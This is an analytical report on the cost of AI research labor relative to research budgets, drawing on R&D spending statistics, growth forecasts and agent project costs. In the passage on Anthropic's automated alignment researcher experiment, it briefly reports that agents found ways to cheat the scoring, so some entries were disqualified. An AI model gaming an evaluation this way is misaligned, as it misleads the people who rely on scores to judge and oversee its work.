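# Can research budgets pay for large amounts of AI research labor?

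## What does it mean to buy research labor from AI, and how could a budget limit it?

A research budget is the money that a government agency, university, foundation or company spends on research and development in a year. It has traditionally paid for people's time, equipment, materials and buildings. It can now also buy AI research labor, which is work such as writing code, analyzing data, searching the literature or proving theorems, done by AI systems and paid for as computing. If this labor becomes good and cheap enough, a funder could add the equivalent of many researchers without hiring anyone. Some forecasters expect the supply of AI research labor to multiply every year. Research budgets do not normally grow that fast, so they, rather than the supply, might limit how much of this labor funders can use.

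### What the money pays for

Running a trained AI model takes computing power, called inference compute. This is separate from training compute, which the developer used to make the model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and providers usually set prices per million tokens.

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting, puts a coding task at 10 to 50 times the tokens of a simple chat prompt, because the agent plans, writes code, runs tests, and repeats these steps to fix its errors. The bill depends on how long the agent works, which is hard to predict. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April, after expanding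 its use of the coding agent Claude Code.

A subscription charges a flat fee instead of billing by use, which works for a person typing at human speed but not for a fleet of agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose 100 or so agents cost $1.3 million in a month, roughly $13,000 each, or about $3,000 each at an optimized rate. No subscription plan covers that much use. Somebody has to pay the difference, and providers have begun to refuse. GitHub, for example, moved its Copilot coding assistant from a flat rate to metered credits. A funder who estimates the price of AI labor from subscription prices will guess too low for any heavy use.

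The remaining option is to buy the machines and run an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. Most of the cost then comes up front, so the average cost per call falls the more the machines are used. The machines also become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that waits three years gets more than three times the computing for the same money.

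AI labor does not necessarily cost less than human labor. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". But Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so it needs computing for its experiments as well as for its agents. Computing counts as labor when it runs an agent that designs an experiment, but as laboratory equipment when it trains an experimental model. An invoice may not separate these uses, so the cost he describes may include both.

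### A unit for AI research labor

Comparing these purchases with hiring requires a common unit. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI research labor that does as much useful research in a year as one human researcher, and c is its price for that year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a similar unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how AI could speed up technological progress. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote-working human researchers who would make the same contribution if frontier AI did not exist.

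The definition depends on output, which is much harder to observe than hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. It also reports that people still set the priorities and judge the results, and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what the agents produce, so the ratio doesn't show that the organization quadrupled its workforce. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to step in at least once. The median researcher there used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Neither sum is a value of c, because nobody has measured how many researchers' worth of work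 the spending produced.

Even better measurement would not give a single exchange rate between AI and human research labor, because AI is very strong at some research tasks and poor at others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the extreme case. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion research-hours to match one year of its output. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, in a world with roughly ten million working researchers. But the gain was in one task, and most other tasks in biology stayed as slow as before. General-purpose models are less uneven, but the rate still varies by task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the group's index of mathematical ability while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

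So the value of c depends on the mix of tasks. It might be a few thousand dollars for someone whose work is mostly computation, but AI may be unable to do a field ecologist's work in a forest at any price. It makes sense to treat c as a range and consider what follows from each value in it.

### The 25-fold forecast

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if current trends last until AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The 25-fold figure is the product of two factors.

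One is inference compute, which they estimate grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year. The stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips had been growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and if the split between training and inference holds steady, inference compute grows at the same pace. They check this estimate against AI companies' revenue, which was growing two- to threefold a year. Each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, so twofold revenue growth would imply 2.7-fold growth in compute.

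The other factor is efficiency, which improves about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that did better on a standard test of general knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold drop. Training trends also support the tenfold estimate. Developers were using 4.5 times more training compute each year, and better algorithms made each unit go about three times further, so effective training compute grew more than tenfold a year. Each doubling of effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Multiplying the tenfold efficiency gain by the other factor, 2.5, gives combined growth of about 25 times a year.

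The authors regard the result as conservative, since it spends all progress on running more copies of equally able models, when developers could run smarter ones instead. Adding gains from techniques applied after the main training run would lift the figure to 75. They also work through slower and faster cases, in some of which AI improves its own software in a feedback loop. The yearly growth factors are these:

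| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | at least 25 |
| Coming decade, no feedback loop | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | at least 12 |
| Coming decade, feedback loop | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 | at least 50 |
| Decade after parity, conservative | no growth | 2.5 | 2 | about 5 |
| Decade after parity, aggressive | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

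The inference column varies little between scenarios. The scenarios differ almost entirely in how cheap a given amount of work becomes, and in all of them the hardware that runs the work at least doubles each year.

More recent measurements give similar or slightly higher rates. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in cost by the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity gives about 34. Multiplying by 4.6 instead would probably count some improvements in how efficiently chips run models twice.

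The forecast estimates what the world's hardware could run, and in a few places it assumes that someone will pay for it. The revenue cross-check assumes that customers will spend two or three times more every year. The 25-fold figure also assumes that research keeps a roughly constant share of all inference, so research funders would have to raise their spending as fast as banks, software firms and everyone else competing for the same chips. The efficiency gains cost money too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, and developers must recover that cost from customers or investors.

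For AI work in general, projections already show a gap between how much work the hardware could do and how much customers would pay for. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If just a fifth of that computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But developers' revenues, growing fivefold annually, would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye see the key uncertainty as whether demand will grow enough to close this gap.

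### What a budget can buy

Suppose a funder has a research budget B and spends a share s of it on AI research labor at a price c. The number of researcher-equivalents it gets is

N = sB/c

For example, a laboratory that puts 10% of a $1 million budget into AI labor has $100,000 to spend on it. That buys two researcher-equivalents at $50,000 each, 20 at $5,000 each, or half of one at $200,000.

The formula is true by definition, and it means that N can grow only through a larger share (s), a larger budget (B) or a lower price (c). From one year to the next, the growth factor of N equals the growth factor of s times that of B, divided by that of c. The share cannot exceed one, while budgets and prices have no such fixed limit. Our laboratory could multiply N by ten by raising its share from 10% to 100%, but it could do so only once, and it would have no staff or supplies left afterwards.

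If c falls tenfold a year, the forecast 25-fold yearly rise in N requires spending on AI labor, sB, to rise 2.5-fold a year. That may be slightly too high. If the tenfold gain is in work done per unit of computing, and computing also gets 49% more performance per dollar each year, then c falls about 15-fold and spending needs to rise only 1.7-fold. Suppose the laboratory starts by spending 1% of its budget, or $10,000, on AI labor, and its budget stays flat. At 2.5-fold growth, AI takes 98% of the budget after five years. At 1.7-fold, it takes the whole budget in the ninth year. Once the whole budget goes to AI, N can grow only as fast as c falls, so on these assumptions a flat budget would slow its growth from 25-fold to 10- or 15-fold a year.

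That conclusion depends heavily on the price continuing to fall, and c may not fall as fast as benchmark prices do. Roodman's figure tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance on tests with clear answers. Researchers tend to want the newest model, and to give it longer tasks once it can manage them, so their cost per useful result may fall more slowly, or for a while not at all. Scarcity could also keep prices up. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and providers have little reason to pass on their savings when supply is short.

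### Too small, too rigid or unwilling

People who say that research budgets will limit AI research labor may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that budgets are too small to buy the number of researcher-equivalents in question, even if a funder spent everything on AI. A laboratory that wants 100 of them at $50,000 each needs $5 million, but it may have only $1 million. For a given number of researcher-equivalents, this claim depends only on the budget, B, and the price of each one, c, so a lower price can make it false. At $10,000 each, the laboratory could just afford all 100, with nothing left for anything else.

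Or they may mean that budgets are too rigid. The money exists, but salaries, leases and multi-year grants have already committed it, or the funder's rules do not make AI use an allowable cost, one that a grantee may charge to a grant. Here the obstacle is the share s. Pointing to the large sums the world spends on research does not answer this version, and a scientist who cannot get a token bill past the grants office has not shown that the university is poor. If the laboratory can never lift its share above 10%, it gets at most a tenth of what it could have had by spending everything, but N still rises each time c falls. Only if the share is stuck at zero can the laboratory buy nothing, however low the price.

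The third possibility is that funders would not choose to spend more. Suppose the price of a researcher-equivalent drops from $50,000 to $5,000. A laboratory could keep spending $100,000 and go from two researcher-equivalents to 20. It could also keep two for $10,000 and spend the other $90,000 on a microscope. If it does that at every price cut, N never grows, however large the budget or loose the rules. Whether this happens depends on how buyers behave, so it can't be determined from budget totals or grant regulations.

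The limited evidence from inside an AI company points toward buying more AI labor. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month for a year would multiply that use about 4,000-fold, and no budget could cover such growth for long. But OpenAI runs its own models on computing it already controls, and faster AI research is its business. A university department that pays the list price out of a fixed grant has much less reason to increase its use so quickly.

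## How much is spent on research, by whom and on what?

The world spent between $2.9 trillion and $3.8 trillion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, depending on how one counts. The lower figure comes from *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025), which estimates $2.87 trillion for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. The higher figure comes from *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026) by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that collects research statistics from its members. *Discovery* (2026), by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives a total of $3.48 trillion.

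Most of the difference comes from inflation, because Bonaglia and colleagues use 2015 dollars and the OECD uses 2024 dollars. US spending, which needs no currency conversion, is $782 billion in 2015 dollars and $1,009 billion in 2024 dollars, or 29% more. Raising the whole $2.87 trillion by 29% gives $3.7 trillion, which nearly closes the gap. The NCSES total is lower than the OECD's because it covers only OECD members and some other economies. None of these totals is exact. For example, Bonaglia and colleagues assume that the last known ratio of R&D to GDP still holds in countries with no recent data.

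AI providers bill in today's dollars, so $3.8 trillion is the better starting point for the world's research budget, though that figure is two years old. *Tracking global R&D since 1959* (2026), from the trade publication R&D World, forecasts spending of $4.43 trillion in 2026 across the 40 largest R&D economies.

All these totals convert currencies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country, instead of at market exchange rates. This makes sense for comparing how many researchers each country can hire, because a salary that is modest in dollars goes further in China, but less sense for chips and tokens, which sell at similar dollar prices in many countries. The OECD puts China's R&D spending level with that of the US at purchasing power parity, but at about half the US level at market exchange rates. The European Union's spending drops from 60% of the US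 level to 43%. These two corrections alone would reduce the world total from $3.8 trillion to about $3.1 trillion, and correcting for other countries with low prices would reduce it further. The correction may be too large for China, where a university can run a Chinese model and pay in yuan.

Much of this money pays for work that few people would call research. Official statistics divide R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* puts basic research at 15% of the US total, applied research at 19% and development at the remaining two thirds. AI can help with development too, especially where it involves writing software, but a claim about how many AI researchers the world's R&D budget could buy is largely about product development.

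### Who spends it

China and the United States each account for nearly 30% of the NCSES total. The figures below are at purchasing power parity, and those for the European Union include Germany and France.

| Country or region | R&D in 2024 ($ billion) | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,028 | 2.7 |
| United States | 1,009 | 3.4 |
| European Union | 612 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 234 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 193 | 3.1 |
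| South Korea | 162 | 5.1 |
| United Kingdom (2023) | 115 | 2.8 |
| France | 93 | 2.2 |
| Taiwan | 77 | 4.1 |

Companies account for most R&D spending in nearly all of these places. Their share in OECD countries rose from 67% in 2010 to 73% in 2024. Bonaglia and colleagues estimate that private money pays for 78% of R&D in both the United States and China, and 79% in Japan and South Korea. In India, South Africa, Mexico, Kenya and Egypt, the private share is below 40%.

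In the United States, companies funded $743 billion of R&D in 2024, and 99% of that money stayed in the business sector. The federal government funded 19% of all US R&D but carried out only 8%, giving the rest of its funding to universities, companies and nonprofit laboratories. An academic scientist who wants to buy AI labor therefore depends mainly on public funding, which is much smaller than the world's total R&D spending.

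Neither pool is growing quickly. The OECD finds that R&D spending in its member countries grew 2.6% after inflation in 2024, the same rate as in 2023. Spending grew more than 5% in Japan, South Korea and Türkiye and 3.4% in the United States, but only 0.4% in the European Union, and it fell in Germany. At 2.6% a year, a budget takes 27 years to double. The 25-fold forecast for AI research effort requires spending on AI labor to grow 1.7- to 2.5-fold every year. Nearly all of that increase would have to come from a larger AI share, s, because the budget, B, grows so slowly.

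Government R&D budgets have been shrinking. Across the OECD, they fell 4.1% after inflation in 2024. Defense was one of the few categories to grow, while energy and environmental research fell 8%. By March 2026, only nine countries had reported comparable budgets for 2025, and theirs fell by more than 5% overall, with a 7.9% drop in the United States. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports a smaller US decline. Based on preliminary figures, federal R&D commitments for fiscal year 2025 were $194 billion, only $100 million less than the year before, though most research agencies committed less. The two accounts can both be right because the OECD measures what governments budgeted, adjusted for inflation, while Gowder's total is what agencies committed, in current dollars.

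### Public funders in the United States

The table shows where the federal money came from in fiscal year 2024. The first column multiplies the $194 billion total by each agency's share, as reported by NCSES, so each entry could be off by about a billion dollars. The second column shows how much university research each agency funded, from NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

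| Agency | R&D commitments ($ billion) | Spent at universities ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 97 | 10.2 |
| Department of Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 49 | 35.5 |
| Department of Energy, including its Office of Science | 17 | 2.9 |
| NASA | 12 | 2.4 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 8 | 7.2 |
| All others | 12 | 6.5 |
| Total | 194 | 64.6 |

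The Defense Department has half of the federal research and development (R&D) money, but the health department funds more than half of federally supported university research. A decision at NIH about AI spending would therefore affect far more academic laboratories than one at the Pentagon. NSF's budget is small by comparison, but most of it goes to universities, and the agency supports fields that NIH mostly does not. About half of federal R&D commitments are for experimental development, including $54 billion for engineering, so the budget for basic and applied research is closer to $100 billion than to the full $194 billion.

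### Universities, foundations and drug companies

US universities spent $117.7 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2024, according to NCSES. The federal government paid for 55% of it and the universities themselves for 26%. Nonprofit organizations, businesses, and state and local governments each contributed 5% or 6%. Spending rose 8.1% that year, but over the previous decade it had grown by an average of 3% a year after inflation.

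Growth has since slowed in at least one large university. UW–Madison (2026) reports research spending of $1.95 billion for fiscal year 2025, up only $13 million, after a rise of nearly 12% the year before. In early 2025, federal agencies ended or halted 145 of its grants, about a third of which were later restored. The university slowed its spending on federal awards while it waited to see what would happen.

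The money is spread very unevenly. Thirty universities account for 42% of the total, and Johns Hopkins alone spent $4.1 billion. The 244 smallest institutions in the NCSES survey spent a combined $164 million, an average of about $670,000 each. A token bill too small to matter to Johns Hopkins could use up the entire research budget of one of these institutions.

Universities spend relatively little on research in mathematics and computing, where AI systems have made some of their most visible advances. Computer and information sciences account for $4.0 billion of university research spending and mathematics and statistics for $1.2 billion, together about 4% of the total. Life sciences account for 57%, and much of that money supports work with patients, animals and cells. Software has a much larger share of business R&D. US businesses performed $722 billion of R&D in 2023, of which NCSES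 attributes $302 billion, or 42%, to software. The largest body of research work that today's AI can do well is therefore in companies, and most of it is product development.

Nonprofit organizations, including charitable foundations, funded $6.7 billion of US university research in 2024. That was 6% of the total, but their share was around 20% in economics and political science, where projects often require mainly people's time, data and computing. Nonprofits also fund about 9% of all basic research in the United States.

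US chemical manufacturers, most of whose research is on medicines, performed $137 billion of R&D in 2023, nearly three times the R&D budget of the whole federal health department. Part of the $137 billion went to clinical trials. Worldwide totals are higher, since Japanese and German companies also have large R&D budgets and devote 7% to 10% of them to pharmaceuticals.

### What the money buys

Two official surveys show how US companies and universities divide their research spending by type of cost. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* covers the $681 billion of domestic R&D that companies paid for themselves in 2023. NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost* covers the $117.6 billion that universities spent on R&D in fiscal year 2024. The categories do not match exactly, and a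 dash means that the survey has no separate line for that cost.

| Type of cost | Companies (%) | Universities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 50 | 44 |
| Pay in company stock | 12 | – |
| Temporary and leased staff | 4 | – |
| Equipment | 2 | 3 |
| Materials and supplies | 5 | – |
| Rent and depreciation | 5 | – |
| R&D by contractors and partners | 7 | 9 |
| Other purchased services | 3 | – |
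| Royalties and licenses | 1 | – |
| Software | – | 0.2 |
| Other direct costs | 11 | 22 |
| Overhead | – | 22 |

Wages, stock and temporary staff make up 66% of what companies spend on R&D. Companies pay about $199,000 a year in wages and benefits per full-time-equivalent R&D employee, or $242,000 with stock. These figures cover R&D that companies do for themselves and for outside customers. They are useful benchmarks for c, the price of a researcher-equivalent, although the average includes technicians and support staff.

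The university figure looks lower partly because of how universities keep their accounts. They pass 9% of their research money to partner institutions, which use some of it to pay their own staff. Wages make up 48% of the rest. Some of the overhead that universities charge for shared costs, such as buildings and administration, also pays for people. The survey counts materials, travel and outside services under other direct costs, so it doesn't show how much goes to each.

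Equipment is a small share of spending in both columns, but the company figure is too low because it includes only items that companies write off at once. Expensive machines count as investment, and companies spread their cost over several years as depreciation. In 2023, companies invested $38 billion in R&D facilities and other long-lived assets, including $23 billion in machinery and equipment and about $5 billion in buildings.

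The mix of costs also varies greatly between industries. NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* gives figures for companies with fewer than ten employees. In computer systems design, wages are 76% of R&D costs and payments to outside researchers are 5%. In biotechnology, wages are 33% and payments to outside researchers are 40%. Companies this small may not be typical, but the differences show why a single average across industries would mislead. A software company buying AI labor would mostly be choosing between tokens and its own staff. A small biotechnology company would more often be choosing between tokens and a contractor, and might still need the contractor for laboratory work.

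### What already goes to computing

Neither survey has a category for computing as a whole or for AI. A company that rents cloud computing or pays for tokens might report the cost under purchased services, leases or other costs, all of which include many other things. The clearest figures are for software. US universities spent $249 million on software for research in fiscal year 2024, or 0.2% of their R&D spending. Companies invested $2.7 billion in software for R&D in 2023, equal to 0.4% of the R&D they funded, but that figure covers only software they treat as a long-lived asset.

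NCSES has figures back to 2010 for one group of universities. Their software purchases rose about 2.5-fold, from $98 million in 2010 to $244 million in 2024, while wages doubled from $25.5 billion to $51.1 billion. The 25-fold forecast would require AI spending to grow 2.5-fold in a single year. Software spending grew 12% in the latest year, and nothing in the series looks like the start of a rapid shift. However, universities may have bought more computing in ways that are not recorded as software purchases, and agents that can do a researcher's work are newer than most of these data.

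Companies reported spending $65 billion on artificial intelligence R&D in 2023. This figure covers research about AI, including the salaries of the people who build it, so it doesn't measure how much AI labor the companies bought.

### The share that AI labor could take

If AI labor replaced only researchers, and a funder could spend all the savings on more AI, the AI share of its research budget could rise as high as the share that now pays researchers. For companies this share is uncertain, because NCSES counts researchers separately from technicians and support staff but does not break down their pay. Researchers make up two thirds of full-time-equivalent R&D employees. If all R&D employees earned the same, researchers' wages and stock would be 41% of company-funded R&D. Researchers probably earn more than the other employees, so their share should be between 41% and 62%, the share for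 all R&D employees.

About a fifth of staff pay is stock, which a company can issue without spending cash. To spend the same amount on AI tokens, it would have to raise the cash, for instance by selling shares. Counting only wages and benefits, the range falls to between 33% and 50%.

The share grows if AI also replaces people companies pay indirectly. Temporary staff, contractors, research partners and other purchased services add 14 percentage points, which raises the range from 41–62% to 55–76%. This is a generous upper limit because it treats everything a contractor does as work AI could do, although a contract may also pay for animals, chemicals or a factory trial.

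For universities, the corresponding limits are 44% for all wages and benefits and 53% if the money they pass to partners is included. The 44% is too high for researchers alone because it includes technicians and administrators. The 53% assumes that partners would spend all of that money on work AI could replace. If partners have the same mix of costs as the universities, only about 4 of the extra 9 percentage points are wages and benefits. But some of the outside services counted under other direct costs might also be replaceable.

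Universities now spend far less than these limits on software, but rapidly growing spending on AI would soon reach them. If a university with a flat budget spent 0.2% of it on AI labor in the first year and increased that amount 2.5-fold each year, it would spend more on AI in the seventh year than it now spends on wages.

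## How many researcher-equivalents could existing budgets buy, and what would they add?

One percent of the $3.8 trillion that the world spends on R&D is $38 billion. That would buy 380,000 researcher-equivalents at $100,000 a year each, or 38 million at $1,000. The table applies the formula N = sB/c to other AI shares and to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which commits about $8 billion a year to R&D.

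| Budget | AI share | AI spending | N at $100,000 each | N at $10,000 each | N at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 1% | $80 million | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| NSF | 10% | $800 million | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| NSF | 50% | $4 billion | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| World | 1% | $38 billion | 380,000 | 3.8 million | 38 million |
| World | 10% | $380 billion | 3.8 million | 38 million | 380 million |
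| World | 50% | $1.9 trillion | 19 million | 190 million | 1.9 billion |

The world spends about $380,000 a year on R&D for each of its roughly ten million human researchers. If a share of that budget went to AI, it could buy as many researcher-equivalents as there are human researchers only if each cost no more than that share of $380,000. The limit is $3,800 a year at a 1% share, $38,000 at 10% and $190,000 at 50%. The $190,000 limit is close to the $199,000 that US companies pay in wages and benefits for a year of an R&D employee's time. So half the world's R&D budget could buy enough AI labor to match its human researchers in number, even if AI cost about as much as they do. But the world would have to give up half of what that budget buys now, probably including many of those researchers.

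At $100,000 per researcher-equivalent, AI labor would add little to the workforce NSF supports. The agency funds $7.2 billion of university research. If 44% of that goes to wages and benefits, as it does across university research, and each full-time employee costs $100,000, NSF pays for about 32,000 full-time staff. Spending 1% of its budget on AI labor would add 800 researcher-equivalents at $100,000 each. At $1,000 each, it would add 80,000, or two and a half times the staff NSF supports.

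The world rows are somewhat too high because they use the total at purchasing power parity. Correcting for China and the European Union alone lowers every entry in those rows by nearly a fifth. The supply of agents could also run out before the money does, unless agents come to need far less computing. At the top of Li and Bye's range, two years of hardware production would support agents equivalent to 700 million full-time workers. That is far below the 1.9 billion in the last row, and research would have to share those agents with every other use of AI.

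### What AI research projects have cost

Published project costs give some idea of which column of the table is closest to the truth, though none of them is a value of c. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a team of agents found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the rates Anthropic charges developers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised the agents on managing the project.

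At $100,000 for 60 hours, the agents cost about $1,700 an hour, or $3.3 million for a 2,000-hour year. That would keep a whole team of agents running, but nobody knows how many human researchers the team would replace. Calculating c requires knowing how long people would have taken to find the same attack. If one cryptographer would have needed a year, Anthropic paid $100,000 per researcher-equivalent. The figure would be $1.2 million if the cryptographer had needed a month, and $20,000 if five years. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which makes a month seem too short, but the reviewers may have spent little of that time on this line of attack.

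The $100,000 also covers only one successful search. A funder would have to pay for failed searches too, so its average cost per result would be higher. The figure also leaves out people's time. For about the same price, Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. It found the method in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. At $242,000 a year, the average cost of an R&D employee at a US company with stock included, their time would add about $40,000. Anthropic's researchers probably cost more. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

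Another experiment's costs can be expressed as an hourly rate, which is easier to compare with a salary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested nine agents on using a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days refining methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. Tokens and model training cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, a 2,000-hour year costs about $45,000.

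Judged by the test score, c is probably well below $45,000, because the agents did much better than the people. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement, so the $18,000 would not have bought a clear improvement for someone who wanted a better production model. Anthropic tried only one idea this way, and a wider trial might have gone better. It had also picked a problem with a single objective score, which most research lacks, and it still had to disqualify some entries because agents had found ways to cheat. Anthropic concludes in its technical report that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People still do much of that design, so the price should include their pay.

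Agents' output on open-ended research questions can be close to zero. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the researchers who wrote the papers grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They might have been cheap labor for a researcher who needed the engineering, but c had no finite value for one who needed the answers.

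The price of agent labor varies widely even within software engineering, where agents are easier to compare with people. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of an agent's work by the hours a person would need for the same task. At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, the models he compares cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Over a 2,000-hour year, that is $800 to $80,000, compared with $240,000 for the engineer. But the same models cost much more near the limit of what they can do. On tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, or $700,000 a year, and failed half of them.

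Ord warns that the OpenAI figures rest on an older model's prices and may be several times too high. His method may also overstate costs near a model's limit, because it uses the spending allowed per task, which has to cover the longest tasks and is more than a typical task costs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do longer tasks. Still, his range covers almost the whole table, from about $1,000 to well over $100,000, and a buyer's cost within that range depends heavily on how difficult the work is.

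The formula also treats c as fixed, but c probably rises as a funder buys more labor for the same problem. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor. It then ran agents with budgets that could exceed $10,000 to find each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved as much with the same money. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that budget and less above it.

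The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but as spending rose they fell behind what people would have done with the same money. According to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once they have found those, more spending, such as running the agent a second time, turns up little. The Decoder, a technology news site, compares these horizons with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the contest. It also notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which may do better.

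A funder can slow this rise in c by spreading its money over many problems. Sending agents in different directions on the same problem may also help. In Anthropic's alignment experiment, agents that started from the same place soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But the larger entries in the table would require millions of separate, useful things for agents to work on, and somebody would have to choose them.

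### Keeping up with 25-fold growth

The table covers a single year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold every year. If budgets grow 2.6% a year and the share spent on AI stays fixed, the price of a researcher-equivalent would have to fall by a factor of about 24 (25/1.026) every year for budgets to cover 25-fold growth.

Raising the share helps only briefly. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies N by 50, which equals about 1.2 years of growth at 25-fold per year (ln 50 / ln 25 ≈ 1.2). A share can rise very quickly inside an AI company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI could repeat that increase only if the share were still 1% or less, because it cannot exceed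 100%.

How long a budget can keep up depends on how fast the price falls. The next table assumes that a funder starts by spending 1% of its budget on AI, that its budget grows 2.6% a year, and that it raises AI spending as much as 25-fold growth in N requires.

| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in AI spending | Years until AI takes half the budget | Years until AI takes all of it | Yearly growth in N after that |
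|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-fold | 1.03-fold | never | never | 25-fold |
| 15-fold | 1.7-fold | 8.1 | 9.5 | 15-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10-fold |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5-fold |
| 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3-fold |
| No fall | 25-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.03-fold |

The 10-fold row corresponds to the forecast. Starting from a share of 0.1% instead would add only about two and a half years to it. For most funders, half the budget is a more realistic limit than all of it.

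Even at the slower growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, about 12-fold a year, budgets would not last much longer. If the price falls only fivefold a year, spending must still grow about 2.5-fold a year, so spending that starts at 1% of the budget would reach all of it in about five years.

If the price falls 13-fold a year, as in Roodman's benchmark series, the budget could cover 25-fold yearly growth for a little over seven years. But estimates of the technical progress behind such price falls vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how much less computing developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. These range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole development process, with several around threefold. If the cost of running a model falls at the same rate, and chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, the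 price would fall between 2.2- and 15-fold a year. With threefold algorithmic progress, the price would fall about 4.5-fold a year and the budget would last less than three years.

Larger training runs also make a given ability cheaper to run, which has helped make up the difference between 4.5-fold and the forecast tenfold fall in prices. If training runs grew more slowly, because of their cost or a shortage of power, prices would probably fall more slowly too.

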